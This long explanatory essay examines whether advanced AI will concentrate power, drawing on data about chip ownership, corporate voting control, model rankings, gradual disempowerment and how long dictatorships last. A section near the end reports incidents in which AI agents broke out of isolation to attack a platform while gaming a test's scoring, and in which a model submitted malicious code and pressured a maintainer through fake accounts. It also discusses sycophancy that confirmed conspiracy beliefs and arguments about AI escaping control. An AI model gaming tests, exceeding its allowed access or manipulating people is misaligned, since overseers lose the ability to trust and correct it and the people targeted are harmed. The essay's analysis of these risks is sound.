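The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been shrinking. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smugglers would have to bring in millions of chips to close much of the gap.

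Some of the leading AI developers own very few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
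| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The five together used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's total. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing the adverts and posts that people see. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI thinks the leading labs may take a much larger share of the total within a few years.

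Renting computing power divides control of AI between companies. An OpenAI executive with dangerous plans would be carrying them out on Microsoft's and Oracle's machines, and Anthropic rents from Google, one of its main rivals. This offers some protection, though a provider that sees only a customer's electricity use and bills may not know what the customer is doing. The protection may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both labs are reportedly interested in owning more of their chips.

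The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists several companies that have held the record. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion in capital, which few newcomers can pay. Even Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Governments outside the United States have backed "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects too.

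### Who has the votes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its new shareholders would have almost no control, as Fortune explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

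Spreading ownership of such a company would therefore spread its profits but not control over its AI. Pension funds could own most of Anthropic and still be unable to outvote seven people. The trust is a check on the founders, since they can't choose most of the directors and the trustees don't get richer when the share price rises. But the trust is a small group that the public doesn't elect. Its powers have no end date, though they can be amended.

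Founders control many technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Google's parent, have long held voting majorities through shares with extra votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint the board since a restructuring in October 2025. Most of these arrangements predate the current AI race, so they are better evidence that control is concentrated than that it is becoming more concentrated.

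### How close the leading models are

No company kept a large lead in 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many test results into one index. In January, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48 on it, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By June, Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of any other lab (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On a new version of the index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's best was eight points behind the leader. Google then gained eleven points in three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's newest model third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

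Which company leads also depends on the task. Anthropic had the top model on four of the nine tests in the October index, OpenAI on two, and Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot on one each.

Moonshot's model is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, and Britain's AI Security Institute, whose finding Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*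 (2026).

| Date | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

These figures show no clear trend in the lag for general ability. They may also overstate the open models' ability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% used private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by accident. But the new index also contains different tasks, so some of the increase may reflect real weaknesses that the old index didn't measure.

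### How a small lead could grow

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the one that starts out twice as large stays twice as large. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could let the larger one grow faster and pull further ahead. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could, by building more chips and robots, and the new workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

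The simplest version of his model is:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y is output, Y₀ is initial output and k sets the speed. Suppose k is 1 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

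The formula makes the leader infinitely large at time 0.5, so the model can describe only the years before the leader runs into physical limits.

The follower in this example always stays half a unit of time behind the leader. It reaches 2 at time 0.5, and the leader was there at time 0. So a steady lag of three months doesn't show that a race is staying close, because the same lag means a much larger gap in ability when abilities double every month than when they improve slowly.

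Davidson attaches several conditions to his argument:

- **A majority of world output.** Countries that trade freely with one another grow like a single economy. If the United States had 25% of world output, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson reckons that a similar shift could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.
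- **Willingness to give up some trade.** No country can make advanced chips alone. A leader that cut itself off would lose output at first, though the loss might last only weeks if its economy were doubling that fast.
- **Control over copying.** Followers can copy what the leader has to invent. Davidson finds this the strongest objection.
- **No war.** He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

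Copying would be hard to prevent. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots in German factories, and Germany ends up with the robots. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks a group that had seized the government or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries might do it. But members of such an alliance would have reason to hesitate, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25.

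A single company would find it harder still. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its rivals would catch up in nine months, it would have to double its machines every month to overtake the rest of the world, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson first expected machines to take about a year to double just after AGI, but later decided that they might double faster if AI had already improved itself a great deal by then. He still thinks it unlikely but plausible that one company could overtake the rest of the world, and he is tentative about all of these conclusions. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

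### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The same mathematics could apply sooner inside an AI company, through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Better AI makes research faster, but discoveries get harder because the easy ones come first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose the first improvement takes a month, and each one after that needs 10% more work than the last. If each improvement also makes research 20% faster, the tenth takes less than half a month, and progress keeps accelerating. If each makes research only 5% faster, the tenth takes a month and a half, and progress slows. These numbers are invented, but they show why AI can help researchers a great deal without causing an explosion.

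Recent evidence conflicts on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said a major factor in recent gains was AI that helps build its successors, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

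Both statements could be true. AI might be doing more of the work while the work gets harder, which would keep progress on its old trend. Or the lab may have changed in those weeks, when it released several models. The October finding is older, but it is better evidence because it rests on measurements and did little to make Google look good.

The AI Futures Project became much more confident of rapid progress in November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This large change in the forecast relies heavily on that estimate, and a speed-up at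 one lab would not by itself show that the process can sustain itself.

AI is probably making some AI research faster, but nobody has yet shown that each improvement is bringing the next one sooner. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about once a month, but this doesn't show how much faster they make discoveries. Epoch AI also gave six models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work in November, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter was rising about sixfold a year in 2023, and that growth has slowed since then.

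### Why control might spread instead

**Rivals catch up quickly.** Google's eleven-point jump suggests that a well-funded lab can recover from a bad position in weeks. Researchers change jobs, and companies learn from one another's products. If this continues, anyone at one company who tries to seize power will always face rivals with AI almost as good.

However, the public scores don't measure how far ahead a lab is in private. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public while selected partners used it. If a lab held back each model for three months, an open model that looked three months behind would be six months behind. Also, when three American companies quickly catch up with one another, people outside those companies gain little.

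**Anyone can use open weights.** Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, raise the price or quietly change how it behaves. People could therefore check one company's AI against a model that the company doesn't run, which would be a serious obstacle to anyone who wanted to control what people know. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

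But companies publish model weights by choice and could stop. Training a rival to the best models is expensive, and China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Governments may also want to restrict open models as they grow more dangerous, since users can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI used the open model GLM 5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

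People with access to the same model can also get very different results from it, depending on how much computing power they can pay for. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between the best open and closed models. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, James Tillman argues that some new models keep improving even when they get far more computing power for a task than they had for any task in training. If he is right, the owner of a million chips could use an open model to get answers that nobody else could afford. I think this is the strongest objection to the open-weights argument, because publishing more weights would not reduce that advantage.

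Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Work that only a large company can afford this year may be within a school's budget in two or three years. Falling prices should spread the benefits of AI widely, and they make it hard for anyone to keep a monopoly on a particular ability.

Power depends more on who has the best AI, though. Cheap access to last year's AI would help a small country's doctors much more than it would help its army against an opponent with this year's AI. The best AI also keeps getting more expensive to build. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

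**A government with a loyal army can overrule an AI company.** Other countries have leverage too. Dutch machines are essential for making advanced chips, for example, and Davidson doubts that any country could quickly do without foreign suppliers.

This leverage is very uneven. American companies own most of the computing power, so the American government could do far more than any other. Its intervention might only move control from executives to officials, though, and most countries could do little to influence American executives or officials.

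Space could make the difference permanent. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, since SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so nearly all of it is in space. A country that had 90% of the world's output for a while could claim 90% of the energy in space and keep it after others had copied its technology. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or by attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude others but not to use it. It also isn't clear that the first to arrive could claim more than its share.

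**New technology spreads slowly.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI also has to go through several stages, from inventing a method to making a useful product from it to getting people to adopt the product. Each stage takes time, especially in work such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. They expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power.

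Some recent evidence fits their view. Claude Fable 5 raised fears of a wave of hacking, but Epoch AI reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, three months is a short time, and a poll of the public would miss a careful attack on a government.

Slow adoption would give societies time to respond to lost jobs and to companies that were growing too powerful. It protects less against a lead that a lab builds internally. A hospital must satisfy regulators, train its staff and earn its patients' trust before relying on AI, but an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day the model finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research also has bottlenecks, such as experiments that take months and need scarce chips. Google DeepMind's October finding supports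 this, but if research clearly accelerated at several labs, that would be strong evidence against it.

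## Would the owners keep control of their own systems?

Owning the best chips and models gives someone power only as long as the AI keeps doing what its owner wants. Many people worry that AI will deceive its owners and then seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that could happen without AI plotting against anyone. People hand over one task after another because AI does each of them better, until they can no longer control the outcome.

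### Economy, culture and state

Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than votes do, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody pays her to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so what people want largely determines what firms produce. If AI did the work, most wages would disappear and firms would increasingly produce for other buyers, including AI systems that need chips and electricity.

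Firms that kept people closely involved in decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. They would also have to obey minimum-wage and safety rules that don't apply to machines. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has little reason to become a translator, and a shortage of translators then gives firms another reason to use AI.

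In the milder version of this future, people keep getting richer while their share of all spending shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford food and housing even as the economy booms. They might still have excellent entertainment, because the thinking needed to produce it would be cheap.

**Culture.** Some ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Beliefs that ruined their believers have tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI could create and spread ideas without people.

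Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character named Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these posts and articles became part of the text that companies use to train new models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney survives partly because AI models reproduce it easily, though it has done little harm.

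Human culture might flourish even as it lost influence. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

If AI generated the tax revenue and ran the police and the courts, a government would need its citizens even less than a rentier state does. Crime and corruption might fall, and public services might improve. But legislators might come to rely on AI to suggest laws, draft them and even explain existing law. People would probably need another AI to check its work.

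### Why each might fail to correct the others

People usually expect governments to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape the law and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with far more money, and any favourable laws they won would make them even richer.

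Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income. People can then buy what they want again, but they depend on the state, which no longer depends on them for taxes. If the government also restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help keep that power in check, but it would make the government more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating the voters.

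This is a good reason to be wary of any single remedy, but it doesn't show that a combination would fail. Dependence on the state also need not be disastrous. Pensioners already depend on it, and their votes help protect them.

### How owners could lose control of obedient AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if each AI system did just what its user asked, the economy as a whole could gradually move away from what anyone wanted. Owners would hand over decisions to AI because their rivals were doing so.

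Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes. One has people review every important decision, and her fortune grows by 5% a year. The other leaves everything to AI, and his grows by 15% a year. After 20 years, the careful owner has only 14% of their combined wealth. She still controls her companies, but they now matter much less. The other owner is far richer, but his AI decides what happens to the money. These growth rates are invented, and careful review might slow growth by much less than this example assumes.

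Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argued that owning the capital would not by default keep people in charge. According to Kulveit and colleagues, he compares capital owners to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, however, so the comparison is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they would become poor.

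The argument is strongest when several owners compete. An owner with no rivals could have people check everything, even if that slowed growth. So the competition that protects the public from a single ruler might also push the owners to hand control to AI.

### Would superintelligence absorb its owners' power?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks that even an owner without rivals would lose control. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that people control an AI only if they can do five things:

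- understand what it is doing
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- overrule its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

He argues that people could not do these things with a superintelligence, so the first group to build one would control it only briefly, if at all.

He argues, among other things, that an AI with goals of its own would outwit any attempt to restrain it, and that developers racing each other will neglect safety. He also thinks that even an AI that shared its owner's goals would be beyond meaningful control, because it would think so much faster and more deeply.

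He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. Even loyal staff can't leave every decision until she wakes up. In Clark's account of the paper, they would work around her with good intentions and gradually take over her authority. Clark finds this "quite persuasive".

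The analogy shows that an owner could not make every decision, but not that she would stop getting what she wanted. Shareholders in large companies understand little of what the managers do, yet they usually receive the profits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly allows that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. But shareholders can rely on auditors and courts that work at about the same speed as the company. A superintelligence's auditors would have to be AI too, so the owner's position would depend on whether one AI could reliably check another.

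Aguirre concedes that control might be possible in theory. Developers would have to build systems whose behaviour they could verify mathematically, then extend their abilities slowly and with extreme care. He says this would almost completely reverse current practice, and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argues against building AGI or superintelligence.

### Would shares in AI companies protect the rich?

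Some people hope to escape the "permanent underclass" by getting rich before AGI arrives. Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) that this won't work even for billionaires.

He imagines a world in 2036 or sooner in which AI does nearly all the work. The state still enforces property rights, and a very small group of shareholders collects the profits without contributing anything. Then a war breaks out and the government demands their planes and factories. The owners go to court, so the government arrests them and takes their shares. The AI that runs the arms maker Raytheon now answers to a board of generals and members of Congress, and it goes back to building missiles.

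Governments today have a good reason not to seize private property, because people stop working hard and investing if they expect the state to take the results. An obedient AI would work just as hard for a government that seized it. So the more reliably AI obeys, the less a government loses by seizing it.

Borretti expects the officials to lose power next. People are slow and need sleep, while an AI could organise a counter-attack before a country's leaders woke up. States that removed people from decisions would therefore win wars against states that didn't. The remaining leaders would choose from lists of options drawn up by an AI that could already predict their answers.

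Borretti's argument is convincing about people who only own shares, since a share is worth only what a court will enforce. It is weaker for an executive who personally commands the AI. If the army's weapons are secretly loyal to the executive, the government may be unable to arrest him. Borretti also assumes that the rich have little political power, and he admits that he probably won't persuade readers of this in one essay. Even if the government won, its leaders would become the new small group of owners, and nobody else would gain a say.

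The last step, in which the officials lose power, depends on rivalry between states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that automated military operations could become too complex for people to oversee, but suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control. The paper credits human control over nuclear weapons with helping to prevent a world war, so there is a precedent. An agreement on AI would be harder to check, because a country could leave its officers in place and have them approve whatever the AI proposed.

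### Why owners might stay in charge

Owners have strong reasons to keep AI obedient, because they would lose more than anyone if it stopped serving them. An owner could also learn from an honest AI which decisions she would no longer be able to make in five years if she kept delegating. If companies began to spend their profits on projects that no human wanted, shareholders could replace the systems responsible, and politicians could win votes by promising to stop the waste.

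*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't fully answer this, because it describes many pressures but gives no detailed story in which shareholders, voters and officials all see that they are losing control and fail to stop it. It is easier to imagine the same pressures leaving power with a few people than with nobody.

Warnings might not be enough, though. An executive who learns that her industry is heading for disaster can change her own company, but her competitors may take its customers. She needs an agreement with them, just as rival states need agreements with each other. Advanced AI could help negotiators find agreements and check that everyone keeps them, or it could help each side hold out for more, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

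**People may fight back.** Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, every feedback loop makes things worse and society heads towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past societies have rarely been so passive. People also act on what they expect to happen. For example, depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can cause it to fail. Fear of AI could start mass movements well before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

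That makes it less likely that people would gradually lose power without protest. The resistance could still fail, though, and Jedlička mainly claims only that the future could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow. Serious unrest might even lead governments to automate the police sooner.

**AI doesn't own anything.** As long as the law gives AI no property, its profits belong to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the "A-corp", a legal form for companies run by AI, and accepts that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. But it argues that people could still vote, regulate AI and tax A-corps. These taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because AI may not respond by working less.

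But the paper also says that an owner might sensibly pay her AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Even a small salary could eventually matter. If people's 99% of all wealth grew by 5% a year and the 1% under AI control grew by 20%, the AI share would overtake theirs in about 34 years. These numbers are invented too, and voters could change the rules long before then if elections still worked. The reply therefore depends on the political power that *Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to lose.

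**People could trade with AI.** If AIs ended up with goals and property of their own, people might still gain by trading with them, since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. Someone who owns land, for example, can live on the rent without working, much as a retired person can live on savings.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) challenges this with a mathematical model. Turning down a trade is safe only if people can keep what they already have. If an AI can outbid them for land, energy and materials, they may become poorer without agreeing to any trade. Economic growth might make people very cheap to support, but an AI with insatiable goals would still want the resources they use.

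Very unequal partnerships do last in nature. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, live permanently inside their hosts, and people have kept domesticated animals for thousands of years. The paper responds that people would now be in the animals' position. It accepts that laws could protect people if the laws still held after people had lost their leverage, and that institutions can protect a weak party by giving a strong one more to lose from conflict. So trade is a good reason to expect people to live well under such laws, but it doesn't explain who would enforce the laws.

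### Evidence from AI in use today

*Who's in Charge?* looks for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two are at Anthropic.

AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", for three dangers: that Claude could distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or make personal decisions for them. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's.

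| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs really had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 0.3% |

Severe potential for the other two dangers was rarer than for distorted beliefs, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In some cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the targets of elaborate conspiracies. In others, it wrote entire romantic messages at users' request, which they sent almost unchanged and later regretted. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three dangers, compared with under 1% of those about software.

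These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the kind of people who gave feedback may have changed.

The most worrying finding for the future is that users rated these conversations higher than average. If people prefer an AI that takes over their decisions, companies competing for users have a reason to provide one, which is the kind of incentive *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. But the study covered only single conversations and mostly measured what could happen to a user rather than what did, so it can't show whether people are losing political or economic power.

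Two incidents in July 2026 looked more like a loss of control. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had communicated and joined the attack, although they should have been isolated. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

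The other incident happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. When it repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but wrote more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

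These incidents show that today's AI can do things its operators never intended and that agents can cooperate without permission, but not that a superintelligence would take power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes one theory in which training could lead AI to game its tests, develop goals that nobody intended and seek power to achieve them. Breaking into a company to learn about a scoring system fits the part about gaming tests, but it is much weaker evidence of lasting goals or a desire for power. People discovered and investigated both incidents, which they might be unable to do with a far more capable AI. But developers may learn from such failures and build safer systems.

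### The trade-off between obedience and concentration

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in making AI obey. An AGI with its own goals might dominate humanity, but an AGI that did what a few people wanted would let those people dominate everyone else.

Whether more obedient AI makes everyone else safer depends on the size of two dangers, rule by AI and rule by a few people. A simple calculation with invented probabilities shows this, though it treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which many would dispute.

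| Chance that AI obeys its owners | Chance that most people lose power if it doesn't | Chance that most people lose power if it does | Total risk | Part of the risk that comes from obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 89% | 91% |

If the owners are fairly unlikely to abuse their power, as in the top two rows, more obedience cuts the total risk almost in half, although most of the remaining risk comes from the owners. If they are very likely to abuse it, more obedience raises the total risk slightly. Anyone working on making AI obey therefore has to assume something about who will give the orders.

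The probabilities may also affect one another, since better engineering would remove the doubts about an AI's loyalty that might make a coup plotter hesitate. Obedient AI would also help the owners less than the table suggests. The executive in Aguirre's analogy loses control even though her staff are loyal, and the owners in *Gradual Disempowerment* lose it because they have to keep up with their rivals.

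## Could rule by a few last for ever?

Owners who keep their AI obedient and use it to rule could still lose power in the ways that earlier rulers did. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Generals stage coups, crowds revolt, and rulers die and leave power to people with other ideas. New technology can upset a ruling order, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Some rulers cause their own downfall. Sonin observes in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that many dictatorships end in a series of disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union. Rule by a few could last for ever only if AI removed nearly all of these dangers.

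### How long dictatorships last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in *New Data Set*. They define a regime as the basic rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them, so a regime can outlast its leader. Opponents removed the average dictator after about seven years, but the average regime lasted about fourteen. Military regimes had a 13% chance of ending in any given year, compared with 2% for monarchies. More than half of the regime breakdowns led to another autocracy.

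If a regime's chance of ending is r in every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − r)^t. Its half-life is the number of years it takes for that chance to fall to 50%.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | Practically none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
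| 0.00007% | About 1 million years | 99.9% |

A regime needs a yearly risk of ending below about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. That is nearly 30,000 times lower than the risk for monarchies, which had the lowest risk of the dictatorships in the data.

In practice, the risk of a regime breaking down varies over time. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (2018), Djuve, Knutsen and Wig followed more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. About 20% of existing regimes broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, compared with only 1–5% in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War. They also count smaller changes than Geddes and her colleagues do, dividing the Iranian monarchy of 1925–1979 into three regimes, for example. Any average lifespan therefore depends partly on what counts as an ending.

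One of the longer-lived regimes in their data is Tokugawa Japan, which they date from 1615 and which fell in 1868. It kept most foreigners out and almost completely suppressed guns. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave the government a reason to rearm. Isolation may have helped the regime last for two and a half centuries, but it had no control over technology developed abroad, such as steamships.

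### What changes when a dictator dies

The evidence suggests that death is not the main threat to dictatorships, so a cure for ageing might not transform them. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor describe their study of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

| What happened next | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
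|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |

When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in power, the prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution named someone else. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that the people around a dying dictator have usually chosen to support him and would risk their own privileges by fighting over the succession. Even among highly personal dictatorships, with no strong party or army to manage the succession, only 22% collapsed when the leader died. This figure slightly understates the danger that a leader's death poses to a regime, because leaders who die in office have already avoided every coup.

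The researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people stopped ageing. Most dictators lose power before old age would end their rule.

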